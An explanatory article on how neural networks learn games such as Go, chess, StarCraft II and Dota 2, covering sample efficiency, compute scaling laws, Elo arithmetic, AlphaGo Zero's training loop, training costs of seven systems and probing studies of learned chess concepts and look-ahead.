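# Sample efficiency and compute scaling of neural networks on strategic games and reasoning tasks

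## What does it mean for a network to learn a game efficiently?

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It matters most for neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, because the networks that beat the best human players at Go, chess and several video games practised far more than any person could in a lifetime. A network for the team video game Dota 2 needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, according to *Dual experience replay enhanced deep deterministic policy gradient for efficient continuous data* (2025). A related subject, compute scaling, is how skill rises with the amount of computation developers use. Both now matter outside games because developers use trial and reward, the method behind these networks, to train language models in mathematics and programming.

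### How a network learns

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of connected units, loosely inspired by brain cells, in which each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. In a Go program, the input numbers describe the stones on the board and the output numbers rate the possible moves. No programmer writes the rules for turning the inputs into the outputs. Whatever the network has learned is in its weights, which may number in the thousands or, in the largest language models, in the trillions.

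Training starts from random weights, so the network's first moves are random. At each step, the training program compares the network's output with a target, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the output closer, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues explained in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (2019) that large shifts overwrite what the network learned earlier, so the shifts have to be small, which is one reason networks need so much practice.

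If the target is a human expert's move, the network learns to imitate the expert. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network has no examples to copy and learns from rewards instead. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop, in which the program observes the state of the game, takes an action, receives a reward and observes a new state, and training adjusts the weights to increase the expected total reward. In Go the reward is the win or loss at the end, so a program may have to play a couple of hundred moves before it gets feedback on any of them.

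In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself or its earlier versions. It needs no human games, and its opponent starts as a beginner too and improves along with it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by combining self-play with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. They then apply RL, often with a verifiable reward, which a program can compute exactly because the answer is either right or wrong. A language model therefore starts RL with a great deal of human knowledge already in its weights, while AlphaZero starts with only the rules of the game. Any comparison of how much practice the two needed depends on whether pretraining counts as practice.

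### Experience, training compute and inference compute

Saying that one program learns more efficiently than another means little without specifying whether it uses less experience, training compute or inference compute. Researchers count experience in samples, and a sample may be a game, a move, a video frame or a token of text, so every figure needs its unit. Training compute is the total arithmetic done in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Inference compute is the arithmetic the trained program does when it plays or answers, including any search and any written reasoning.

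A network can need a great deal of experience to learn a game but little computation. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own two sides. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones allowed training runs of up to two billion samples, far more practice than a human could get. Yet a network could reach perfect play in a little under three hours on one graphics card, because the networks were small and the game was easy to simulate.

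Training and inference are harder to separate in self-play because the network has to play in order to train. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) studied two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and ran the network about 2,000 times to generate games for every run that adjusted the weights. The compute used to generate those games counts as training compute.

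Programs that play equally well can differ greatly in how many games they train on, how much computation their training takes, and how much computation they use per move. Suppose that three programs, called Replay, Volume and Search, reach the same rating at a small board game. Replay trains a large network on a few games, going over each one many times. Volume trains a tiny network on a million games, using each one once. Search also has a tiny network and gets little training, but it examines a hundred thousand positions before every move.

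| Program | Games played in training | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute per move (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^8 |
| Volume | 1,000,000 | 10^13 | 10^5 |
| Search | 10,000 | 10^12 | 10^10 |

Replay needs a thousandth of Volume's experience but a hundred times as much training compute. Which program is better depends on what experience and compute cost and on how many moves the program will play. If every training game requires a paid human opponent, Replay is clearly better. For one exhibition game of 20 moves, Search uses the least compute, with 10^12 FLOP to train and 2 × 10^11 to play. If the program will play a billion moves for the public, Search would use 10^19 FLOP on them, and Volume about 10^14.

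Real systems show the same pattern. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks played better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions, although larger networks need more computation per position. In robotics, experience is often the scarce resource. Even relatively simple tasks can take millions of steps of interaction, according to *Solving robotics tasks with prior demonstration via exploration-efficient deep reinforcement learning* (2026). Letting an untrained program control real machinery can also be expensive and dangerous. Methods that store past experience and train on it again need less new interaction.

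Popular language models can use more compute in deployment than in training. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) put the compute for a single inference at close to the square root of the training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 10^12 FLOP per inference, so a trillion inferences use about as much compute as training did. Developers can also trade one kind of compute for the other. In an example from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a model with a tenth of another's training compute matched its score on a test of graduate-level science questions by using 1.6 million tokens at inference, compared with about 111,000 for the other model.

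A method can therefore be economical even if its sample efficiency is poor. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence and thinks that current systems have very little of it. He still expects inefficient training to pay for itself, because a company can spread the cost over billions of sessions, while a person who needed that much schooling could do only one job at a time. The argument works for common tasks, where a company can sell the same skill many times, but is much weaker for a task that comes up only once.

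### Putting a number on playing strength

Skill at a two-player game shows only against an opponent. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If d is one player's rating minus the other's, then

P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

For a gap of 120 points, 10^(-0.3) is about 0.50, so the stronger player wins with probability 1/1.50, or 0.67 (odds of about two to one). A gap of 200 gives 1/1.316, or 0.76 (a little over three to one), and a gap of 400 gives 1/1.1, or 0.91 (ten to one). The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a slightly different curve and gives 0.66, 0.76 and 0.92. If draws are possible, the formula gives the expected score, counting a draw as half a win.

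FIDE calculates the rating change from each game by subtracting the player's expected score from their actual score and multiplying the difference by a constant, which is 20 for most established players rated below 2400. A player facing an opponent rated 200 points higher has an expected score of 0.24, so a win adds 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points.

An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the group of players who produced it, because adding 1,000 points to every rating leaves every prediction unchanged. Jones fixed the Hex scale by setting perfect play at zero. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption, and Jones notes that Elo ratings carry no information there. In self-play on a game with such cycles, a program could beat its predecessor every time and still only be repeating the same series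 of strategies.

### Why a straight line can be a power law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute, model size or data. Many scaling laws are power laws, in which doubling the input, for example, always multiplies the output by the same factor. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes.

Elo is already a logarithm, though it does not look like one. Behind it stands the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive number γ for playing strength and sets player 1's chance against player 2 at γ1/(γ1 + γ2). Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, pass on a helpful picture: each player holds γ lottery tickets, and a single draw picks the winner. The Elo rating is r = 400 log10(γ). Now suppose that a program's rating rises by c points each time its training compute C grows tenfold, so that

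r = c log10(C) + constant

Put 400 log10(γ) in place of r, divide by 400 and undo the logarithm, and the result is

γ = k × C^(c/400)

where k is another constant. Neumann and Gros made this step explicit, and remarked that earlier researchers had sometimes had a power law in front of them without noticing.

If each tenfold increase in compute adds c = 200 Elo points, the exponent is one half, and strength grows as the square root of compute. A program with ten times its rival's compute then has 3.16-to-1 odds of winning, which is the 76 percent win rate that the Elo formula gives for a 200-point gap. A hundredfold advantage raises the win rate to 91 percent, and a thousandfold advantage raises it to 97 percent. Each further tenfold increase adds the same 200 points but improves the win rate by less.

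Fogelson and colleagues emphasize this last contrast. A win rate cannot exceed 100 percent, but playing strength has no such limit. Chess programs may keep improving as compute is multiplied many more times, but this doesn't help a person who only wants to beat a grandmaster, since a cheap phone can already do that. Two observers of the same program can therefore both be correct when one says it is still improving at a steady rate and the other says more compute has stopped being useful.

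Scaling laws are useful in practice because they let developers plan before paying for compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) gives the example of picking the best network size for a known compute budget. In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, at least until the programs came close to perfect play.

### Strategic games and chains of reasoning

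In a strategic game, a player chooses among many options whose consequences arrive late and depend on another player's choices. Connect Four allows at most seven moves a turn and lasted about 25 moves in Neumann and Gros's training games, which puts a rough upper limit of 7^25, or about 10^21, on the ways such a game can go. For Pentago, with up to 288 moves a turn over about 17 moves, the limit is near 10^42. A player cannot try all of these, and so needs some way to judge a position without playing it out. The delay makes that judgement hard to learn, because a loss at move 200 doesn't show whether the mistake came at move 30 or move 190. The opponent makes it harder still, because the value of a move depends on the best reply to it. In poker, players also hide their cards, so they have to guess at part of the current position.

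A mathematical proof shares some of a game's structure. Each step limits what can follow, the result is judged at the end, and one wrong step can invalidate the rest. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on this similarity in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which uses chess as a small-scale model of how language models learn to reason. They pretrained networks on records of human games and then applied RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise. Using chess let them vary pretraining and RL separately, which is prohibitively expensive with large language models.

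Feedback that comes only at the end is, if anything, a worse problem in reasoning tasks than in board games. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the work that led to it. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that the longest chains of reasoning yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

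Most reasoning tasks, unlike two-player games, have no opponent to automatically supply problems of the right difficulty as the learner improves. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of AlphaZero-style methods in other fields, found no accepted definition of self-play for single-player problems. Two programs that play Hex at random will also still produce a winner, and so a reward to learn from, but a language model with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof. Shen and colleagues point out that this is why RL on reasoning always begins from a pretrained model.

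How much we can learn about AI in general from game-playing networks therefore depends on three questions. Can networks learn this way with a practical amount of experience and computation? Can developers predict how much skill a given amount of each will produce? And do the methods used to master Go also produce superhuman performance in work that has no opponent and no rule for who has won?

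## How does a network teach itself Go, and what did that cost?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives Go about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves a turn. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion using rules for judging positions that programmers had written by hand. Nobody managed to write equally good rules for Go, where the value of a group of stones depends on the rest of the board. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. Its networks had learned to judge positions first from 30 million positions in expert games and then from self-play. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, and AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi.

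### The training loop

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero a single network with two outputs, both meaningless before training. The first, p, gives a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and a pass). The second, v, estimates the game's result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move in a training game, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position, which it adds to the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took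 about 0.4 seconds.

At each position along the path, the search follows the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have tried move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, N(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total for all moves in the position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second part of the score is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

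Suppose that a position has three legal moves, and that the network gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10. Move A captures some stones but allows a strong reply. With c = 1, a Q of 0 for untried moves, and √N counted as 1 at the start, six simulations might go like this:

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | +0.20 |
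| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.40 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B | +0.20 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 | B | +0.30 |

The second simulation goes one move deeper than the first and finds the opponent's reply. The average for A falls to (0.20 − 0.50)/2 = −0.15, and B has the highest score in the third simulation. After six simulations the search has tried A twice and B four times, so its move probabilities, written π, are 0.33 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for C, which reverses the network's preference. The score of C has more than doubled although the search has not visited it, so a longer search would eventually try C.

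The program then plays a move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero chose at random in proportion to the visits, so that the games would differ, and after that it played the most visited move. It also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move might be tried. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for turns where the player to move went on to win and −1 for turns where that player lost. The program stores the position, π and z for every turn.

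Training then shifts the weights to reduce this loss, a measure of error, on positions drawn from the most recent 500,000 games:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those of the search. The third, in which θ stands for all the weights and λ is a small constant, discourages large weights. If the network gave the example position a value of 0.10 and the player won, the first term is 0.90² = 0.81. The second is −(0.33 log 0.60 + 0.67 log 0.30), or about 0.97, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched those of the search. Training therefore lowers the probability of A and raises that of B in this position and others like it.

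The next games start from better probabilities and values, so the same number of simulations finds better moves, which become the next targets. AlphaGo Zero's developers let a new network generate games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the best network so far. Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero and always used the latest weights (*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*).

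### Why search makes a game a richer lesson

Without search, the network would learn only who won from a game of 200 moves. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes this as a severe shortage of data, because each game yields a single noisy, binary result.

The search probabilities give the network a separate training target for the move at every recorded position. In the example above, the network learns that A was a poor choice whether or not the player went on to win. Wu's program KataGo generated 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 search results for every game result.

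These extra training examples are useful only where the search result differs from the network's own output. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, points out that short searches mostly return the move the network already rated highest, so they produce many positions but little new information. Very deep searches produce good training targets, but too few of them. Braun's program stores the positions from each finished game and trains more often on those where the search changed the move probabilities a lot.

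Learning from search can also make a network stronger than learning from human games. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate human players. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training.

The richer lesson takes more computation. At 1,600 simulations a move, a 200-move game requires 320,000 runs of the network. The search also needs the exact rules to work out the position after any move. These are easy to provide for Go but impossible for most work outside games, although later programs such as MuZero learn their own model of the rules.

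### Strength with and without search

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move on a machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search, having it play its most probable move each time, and it had a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search. Nobody could confirm those odds by direct play, so they are inferred from games involving players of intermediate strength.

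With a single run per move and no search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 89 Elo points below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which searched on 176 GPUs (graphics processors). The network was 684 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play depended on search.

Playing strength in chess also depends on search. Braun's network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations a move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, and the last tenfold increase added 137. These ratings come from matches against the chess program Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits, so they do not translate directly into human ratings.

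### The bill for seven systems

Two of the best-known self-play systems used no tree search. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which each player sees only part of the map and has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Random exploration would almost never find a working strategy, so Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained the network to imitate 971,000 human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). That alone put it above 84 percent of ranked players. They then trained 12 agents against one another in a league. Some agents existed only to find weaknesses in the others, which helped guard against the rock-paper-scissors cycles that can trap plain self-play. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of players.

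OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map and a game takes about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program was trained without human games. The team added rewards for events such as gathering resources, because a win or loss after 45 minutes was too sparse a signal. The program played 80 percent of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. It beat the world champions 2–0, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes available.

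The table lists the resources each system used. "Experience" is what the system trained on, and "chips" means the training hardware unless the entry says otherwise.

| System | Experience | Days | Chips | Training compute (FLOP, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 30 million human positions, then self-play | Several months | 48 TPUs in play; training chips unclear | No sound basis |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million games | 3 | 64 GPUs to adjust the weights; self-play chips not stated | 2.5 × 10^22 |
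| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million games | 40 | As above | 3 × 10^23 |
| AlphaZero (Go), 2017 run | 21 million games | 1.4 | 5,064 TPUs | 5 × 10^22 |
| AlphaZero (Go), 2018 run | Under 200 million games (estimated) | 13 | 5,016 TPUs | Under 5 × 10^23 |
| ELF OpenGo | 20 million games | 9 to 15 | 2,000 GPUs | 1 × 10^23 |
| KataGo | 4.2 million games | 19 | Up to 28 GPUs | 2 × 10^21 |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 human games, then about 1,100 years of play per agent (estimated) | 44 | 384 TPU devices | 2 × 10^23 |
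| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years of play | 180, over 10 months | Up to 1,536 GPUs to adjust the weights, and more to play | 7 × 10^22 |

Most of the FLOP figures are estimates from the published designs. In AlphaGo Zero's smaller network, each main layer applies 3-by-3 filters with 256 inputs and 256 outputs at 361 points, which takes about 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP. The network has 39 such layers, so one evaluation takes about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP. Multiplying by 1,600 simulations, 200 moves and 4.9 million games gives 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Adjusting the weights adds less than one percent, so nearly all the compute goes into playing the games. The length of 200 moves is an assumption. Berner and colleagues put a typical game of Go at 150 moves, while *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) mentions games of more than 250.

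Berner and colleagues reported 770 petaflop/s-days of compute for OpenAI Five. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The compute in the AlphaStar entry is an estimate based on the assumption that its chips ran at a third of their top speed. Its years of play are calculated from the 50,000 game steps that each agent's training hardware processed per second. Each step was used twice, and steps were about 0.37 seconds of play apart.

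Published training figures for the same system can differ a great deal. AlphaZero's Go training is the clearest case, because there were two runs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported 34 hours on 5,000 self-play TPUs, or 170,000 TPU-hours. The final paper a year later reported 13 days on the same number of TPUs, or about 1.5 million TPU-hours. Wu's comparison uses 41 TPU-years, about 360,000 TPU-hours, which matches neither. For ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open copy of AlphaZero, *ELF OpenGo* (2019) gives nine days of training, Facebook AI Research's web page gives 15, and Wu counts 13 or 14 up to the released version. AlphaStar's training is often given as 200 years of play per agent, but according to DeepMind, as quoted by the technology site bit-tech, that figure is for an earlier version from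 January 2019, which trained for 14 days.

OpenAI Five used nearly the same amount of compute as the Go programs, even though it played for 45,000 years, because the Go programs searched before each move. AlphaGo Zero used about 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP on each move of a training game, while one decision for one hero in OpenAI Five took a single run of a network with 159 million weights, or roughly 3 × 10^8 FLOP. Berner and colleagues also found that they could not reduce the amount of experience needed by reusing it. Early in training, using each sample two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from learning to play competently.

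A person who plays three games of Go a day for 50 years plays 54,750 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 90 times as many, 4.9 million, in its short run of three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

### How KataGo cut the compute by a factor of fifty

Wu trained KataGo on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo. Both used the same model of GPU, so the difference is not due to faster chips. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both used the same amount of search.

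To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one change at a time in shorter runs of about two days and measured how much longer training took to reach the same rating. The largest effect came from training KataGo to also predict who will own each point of the board at the end of the game and the winning margin. Without these targets, training took 1.65 times as long. If the network misjudges one corner, the ownership error appears in that corner, whereas losing the game doesn't show which part of the board it misjudged.

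KataGo also varied the depth of its searches. Learning to predict results requires many finished games, and therefore quick searches, but good move targets require deep ones. KataGo ran a deep search of 600 to 1,000 simulations on a quarter of its turns and a quick one of 100 to 200 on the rest, and trained only on the positions with deep searches. This gave a factor of 1.37. Layers that combine information from the whole board gave 1.60, and predicting the opponent's next reply gave 1.30. Making the search try unlikely moves and then removing the wasted trials from the targets gave 1.25. Wu also gave the network some facts about Go as input, such as which stones are open to a standard capturing sequence, for a factor of 1.55.

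These factors multiply to about 9.1. Wu suspects the true product is higher, because the benefits of several changes were still growing when the short runs ended. Wu also attributes part of the remaining gap to better engineering. KataGo also began with a small network and moved to larger ones as it improved, so its early games took little compute.

KataGo reduced compute much more than it reduced the number of games needed for training. It played about a fifth as many games as ELF OpenGo, and only 14 percent fewer than AlphaGo Zero's short run. Its improvements would therefore help much more with cutting electricity costs than with training against real opponents, where the number of games is the main constraint.

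The compute used to train the first system that masters a task is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what repeating the achievement will take than as an estimate of it. OpenAI's own project also shows this. Once the design had settled, Berner and colleagues trained a new network, called Rerun, with 150 petaflop/s-days, about 20 percent of the original compute, and it won over 98 percent of its games against the original. They could not have started with Rerun, because its design came out of the previous ten months of work.

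This does not fully carry over to other tasks. The changes that Wu classes as specific to Go, the ownership and score targets and the extra input facts, account for a factor of about 2.6 out of the 9.1, and someone would have to find equivalents for a new task. The best settings can differ even between board games. Braun considered tuning the chess program on small Go boards, which would have taken less compute, but decided the results were unlikely to transfer.

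More efficient training has not always reduced total compute. KataGo's developers used the efficiency gains to train stronger networks, which had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days by the time of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is about 29 times the 513 GPU-days used in the run that beat ELF OpenGo.

### What a strong network costs now

The most detailed recent figures are for chess. Braun trained a network from random weights in 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs, using 3.25 million games. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the 480 GPU-hours cost about $1,400. The network has only 6.3 million weights, and the run's 100 billion simulations took at most about 10^20 FLOP. AlphaZero's chess training took 44 million games and, by the same kind of estimate, about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or eighty times as much.

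The two programs have not shown equal strength, however. Braun's network scored 53 percent against a Stockfish limited to 200,000 positions a move. AlphaZero beat an older Stockfish that examined 60 million positions a second, winning 155 and losing 6 of 1,000 games. It is fair to conclude that a very strong chess network now costs about as much as a laptop, and that matching AlphaZero costs more, by an unknown amount. *Search-contempt* (2025) also puts the cost of generating AlphaZero's tens of millions of chess games in the millions of dollars.

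KataGo's run remains the best-documented cheap route to superhuman Go. At the same $3 an hour, its 513 GPU-days would cost about $37,000, and less on current chips that do more work per dollar. Recent research tries to make training more efficient by changing where games start. A program that always starts from an empty board has to play through the opening before it reaches the positions it most needs to practise. Go-Exploit starts some games from stored positions instead, and *Regret-Guided Search Control* describes it as more sample-efficient than AlphaZero in Connect Four and nine-by-nine Go. Braun's program started about half of its games from stored positions.

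### Feasible for whom?

Training can be feasible in money, time or experience, and it can meet one of these limits without meeting the others. It is feasible in money if a university group could pay for it, say with $100,000 at $3 per chip-hour, and in time if it finishes within three months. It is feasible in experience if it takes no more practice than one person could get in a playing lifetime, which is the 54,750 games above or, for a video game, ten years of total playing time (eight hours a day for 30 years).

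KataGo is the only one of the seven systems that passes on cost. AlphaZero's 2017 run would cost about $500,000 and its 2018 run nearly $5 million. ELF OpenGo would cost between $1 million and $2 million. AlphaGo Zero's two runs would cost less than $1 million and about $5 million on ELF OpenGo's hardware. AlphaStar used 384 devices with four chips each, which would cost about $5 million. OpenAI Five would cost at least $6 million for the GPUs that adjusted its weights, not counting the machines that played the games. AlphaGo's training cost is unclear, but most universities could not have afforded its several months of work at DeepMind. All seven systems were within a large company's budget.

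Nearly all of them pass on training time, except OpenAI Five, which trained for 180 days, and possibly AlphaGo. But the times are short partly because of money. AlphaZero finished its 2017 run in 34 hours because 5,000 chips played games in parallel. On a single chip, the same games would have taken almost 20 years.

Every system needed more than a human lifetime of games. KataGo needed 77 lifetimes, each AlphaStar agent needed about 110 on top of its human examples, and OpenAI Five needed 4,500. AlphaGo started from 30 million expert positions, which amount to roughly 150,000 games, or nearly three lifetimes, before any self-play. This did not matter to the developers, because simulated games are cheap. At $3 per chip-hour, a game cost about one cent for KataGo and less than 20 cents for AlphaGo Zero's long run. If each of KataGo's 4.2 million games had needed a human opponent paid $10 a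 game, the opponents would have cost $42 million, more than a thousand times the cost of the chip time.

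## Do these networks learn strategy or only patterns?

Superhuman results alone do not show that a program thinks strategically. AlphaZero looks ahead using a tree search that programmers gave it, but its network rates a position in a single run without trying any moves. The open question is whether the network works out what will happen several moves later or only matches the position to similar ones from its training. Some researchers have looked for evidence in the numbers that networks compute as they play, and others have looked for opponents that a superhuman player should beat easily but doesn't.

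### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess players describe positions with concepts such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games, also computes these concepts. For each position, each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. The study used probes, which are simple formulas that predict a concept from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. If a probe is accurate in new positions, the layer contains information about that concept that a weighted sum can extract.

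The team drew positions from 100,000 human games. It took some concepts from the evaluation formula of the chess program Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. It fitted probes to every layer at many points during a million training steps. For numerical concepts, it measured accuracy by r², which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one.

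For Stockfish's overall evaluation, r² was very low at first, began to rise after 16,000 steps, and was above 0.75 by the tenth layer at step 64,000. At that level, the probe's typical error is half that of always guessing the average. Probe scores for many other concepts began to rise around step 32,000, only 3 percent of the way through training. Early in training, the network's own evaluations depended mostly on the number and value of the pieces. King safety and mobility became important later. A second training run followed nearly the same course.

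The probes also gave a first sign of look-ahead. They could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate when reading deeper layers, so the network seems to compute the consequences of at least one future move. But this evidence is only correlational, because the probes might be detecting something that usually accompanies a mating threat, and the network might not use the information they detect.

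Human concepts can be harder to read from a network's deeper layers than from its early ones. McGrath and colleagues found that information about threats in general was easiest to read in early layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a grandmaster-strength chess network with 270 million weights. Probes for concepts such as control of the center were up to 85 percent accurate in early layers but 50 to 65 percent accurate in deeper ones. The network may use human concepts as intermediate steps, or its deeper layers may store them in a form that simple probes cannot read.

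### New concepts for grandmasters

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that people have already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people lacked. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had also examined, then solved for a set of weights on the activations that gave the preferred line a higher score. Each set of weights was a candidate concept.

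A candidate concept had to pass two tests. First, it had to be teachable, meaning that after training on examples of it, a weaker version of the network chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new examples. Second, it had to be novel, meaning it fitted the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games.

Four grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They solved one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves in a second set, and solved a third set unaided. Between the first set and the third, their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. If the three sets were equal in size, each had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the gains amount to about five, three, two and one more correct answers. No comparison group solved the puzzles without the teaching, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The results still suggest that the network had learned something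 more general than memorized positions, since the grandmasters could apply it to new positions.

### Future moves in a single run

The most direct evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's method. The version researchers have studied uses a transformer, the network design behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier for researchers to locate information in the network.

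Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network represents future moves. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, removed those that a smaller network could solve, and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved without search. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice.

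To test this, the team used a method called activation patching. They made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle, for example by adding or removing a piece, chosen so that Leela's preferred move changed but a weaker network's output barely did. They ran Leela on the altered copy and saved its activations, then ran it on the original puzzle with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by the saved ones. If the probability of the winning move fell sharply, Leela had been using the information stored there.

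Replacing the activations for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability, so a reduction of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Among squares other than the altered one and the destinations of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 37 percent.

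A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same method on a network with random weights. The probe shows that the network contains this information, and the intervention shows that the network uses it.

Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that the network had solved, so their results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found effects from the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth turns), although the signal for the seventh was weak. In a set of 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disturbing the squares for one line often made the network switch to the other. The size of these effects depended strongly on the type of position.

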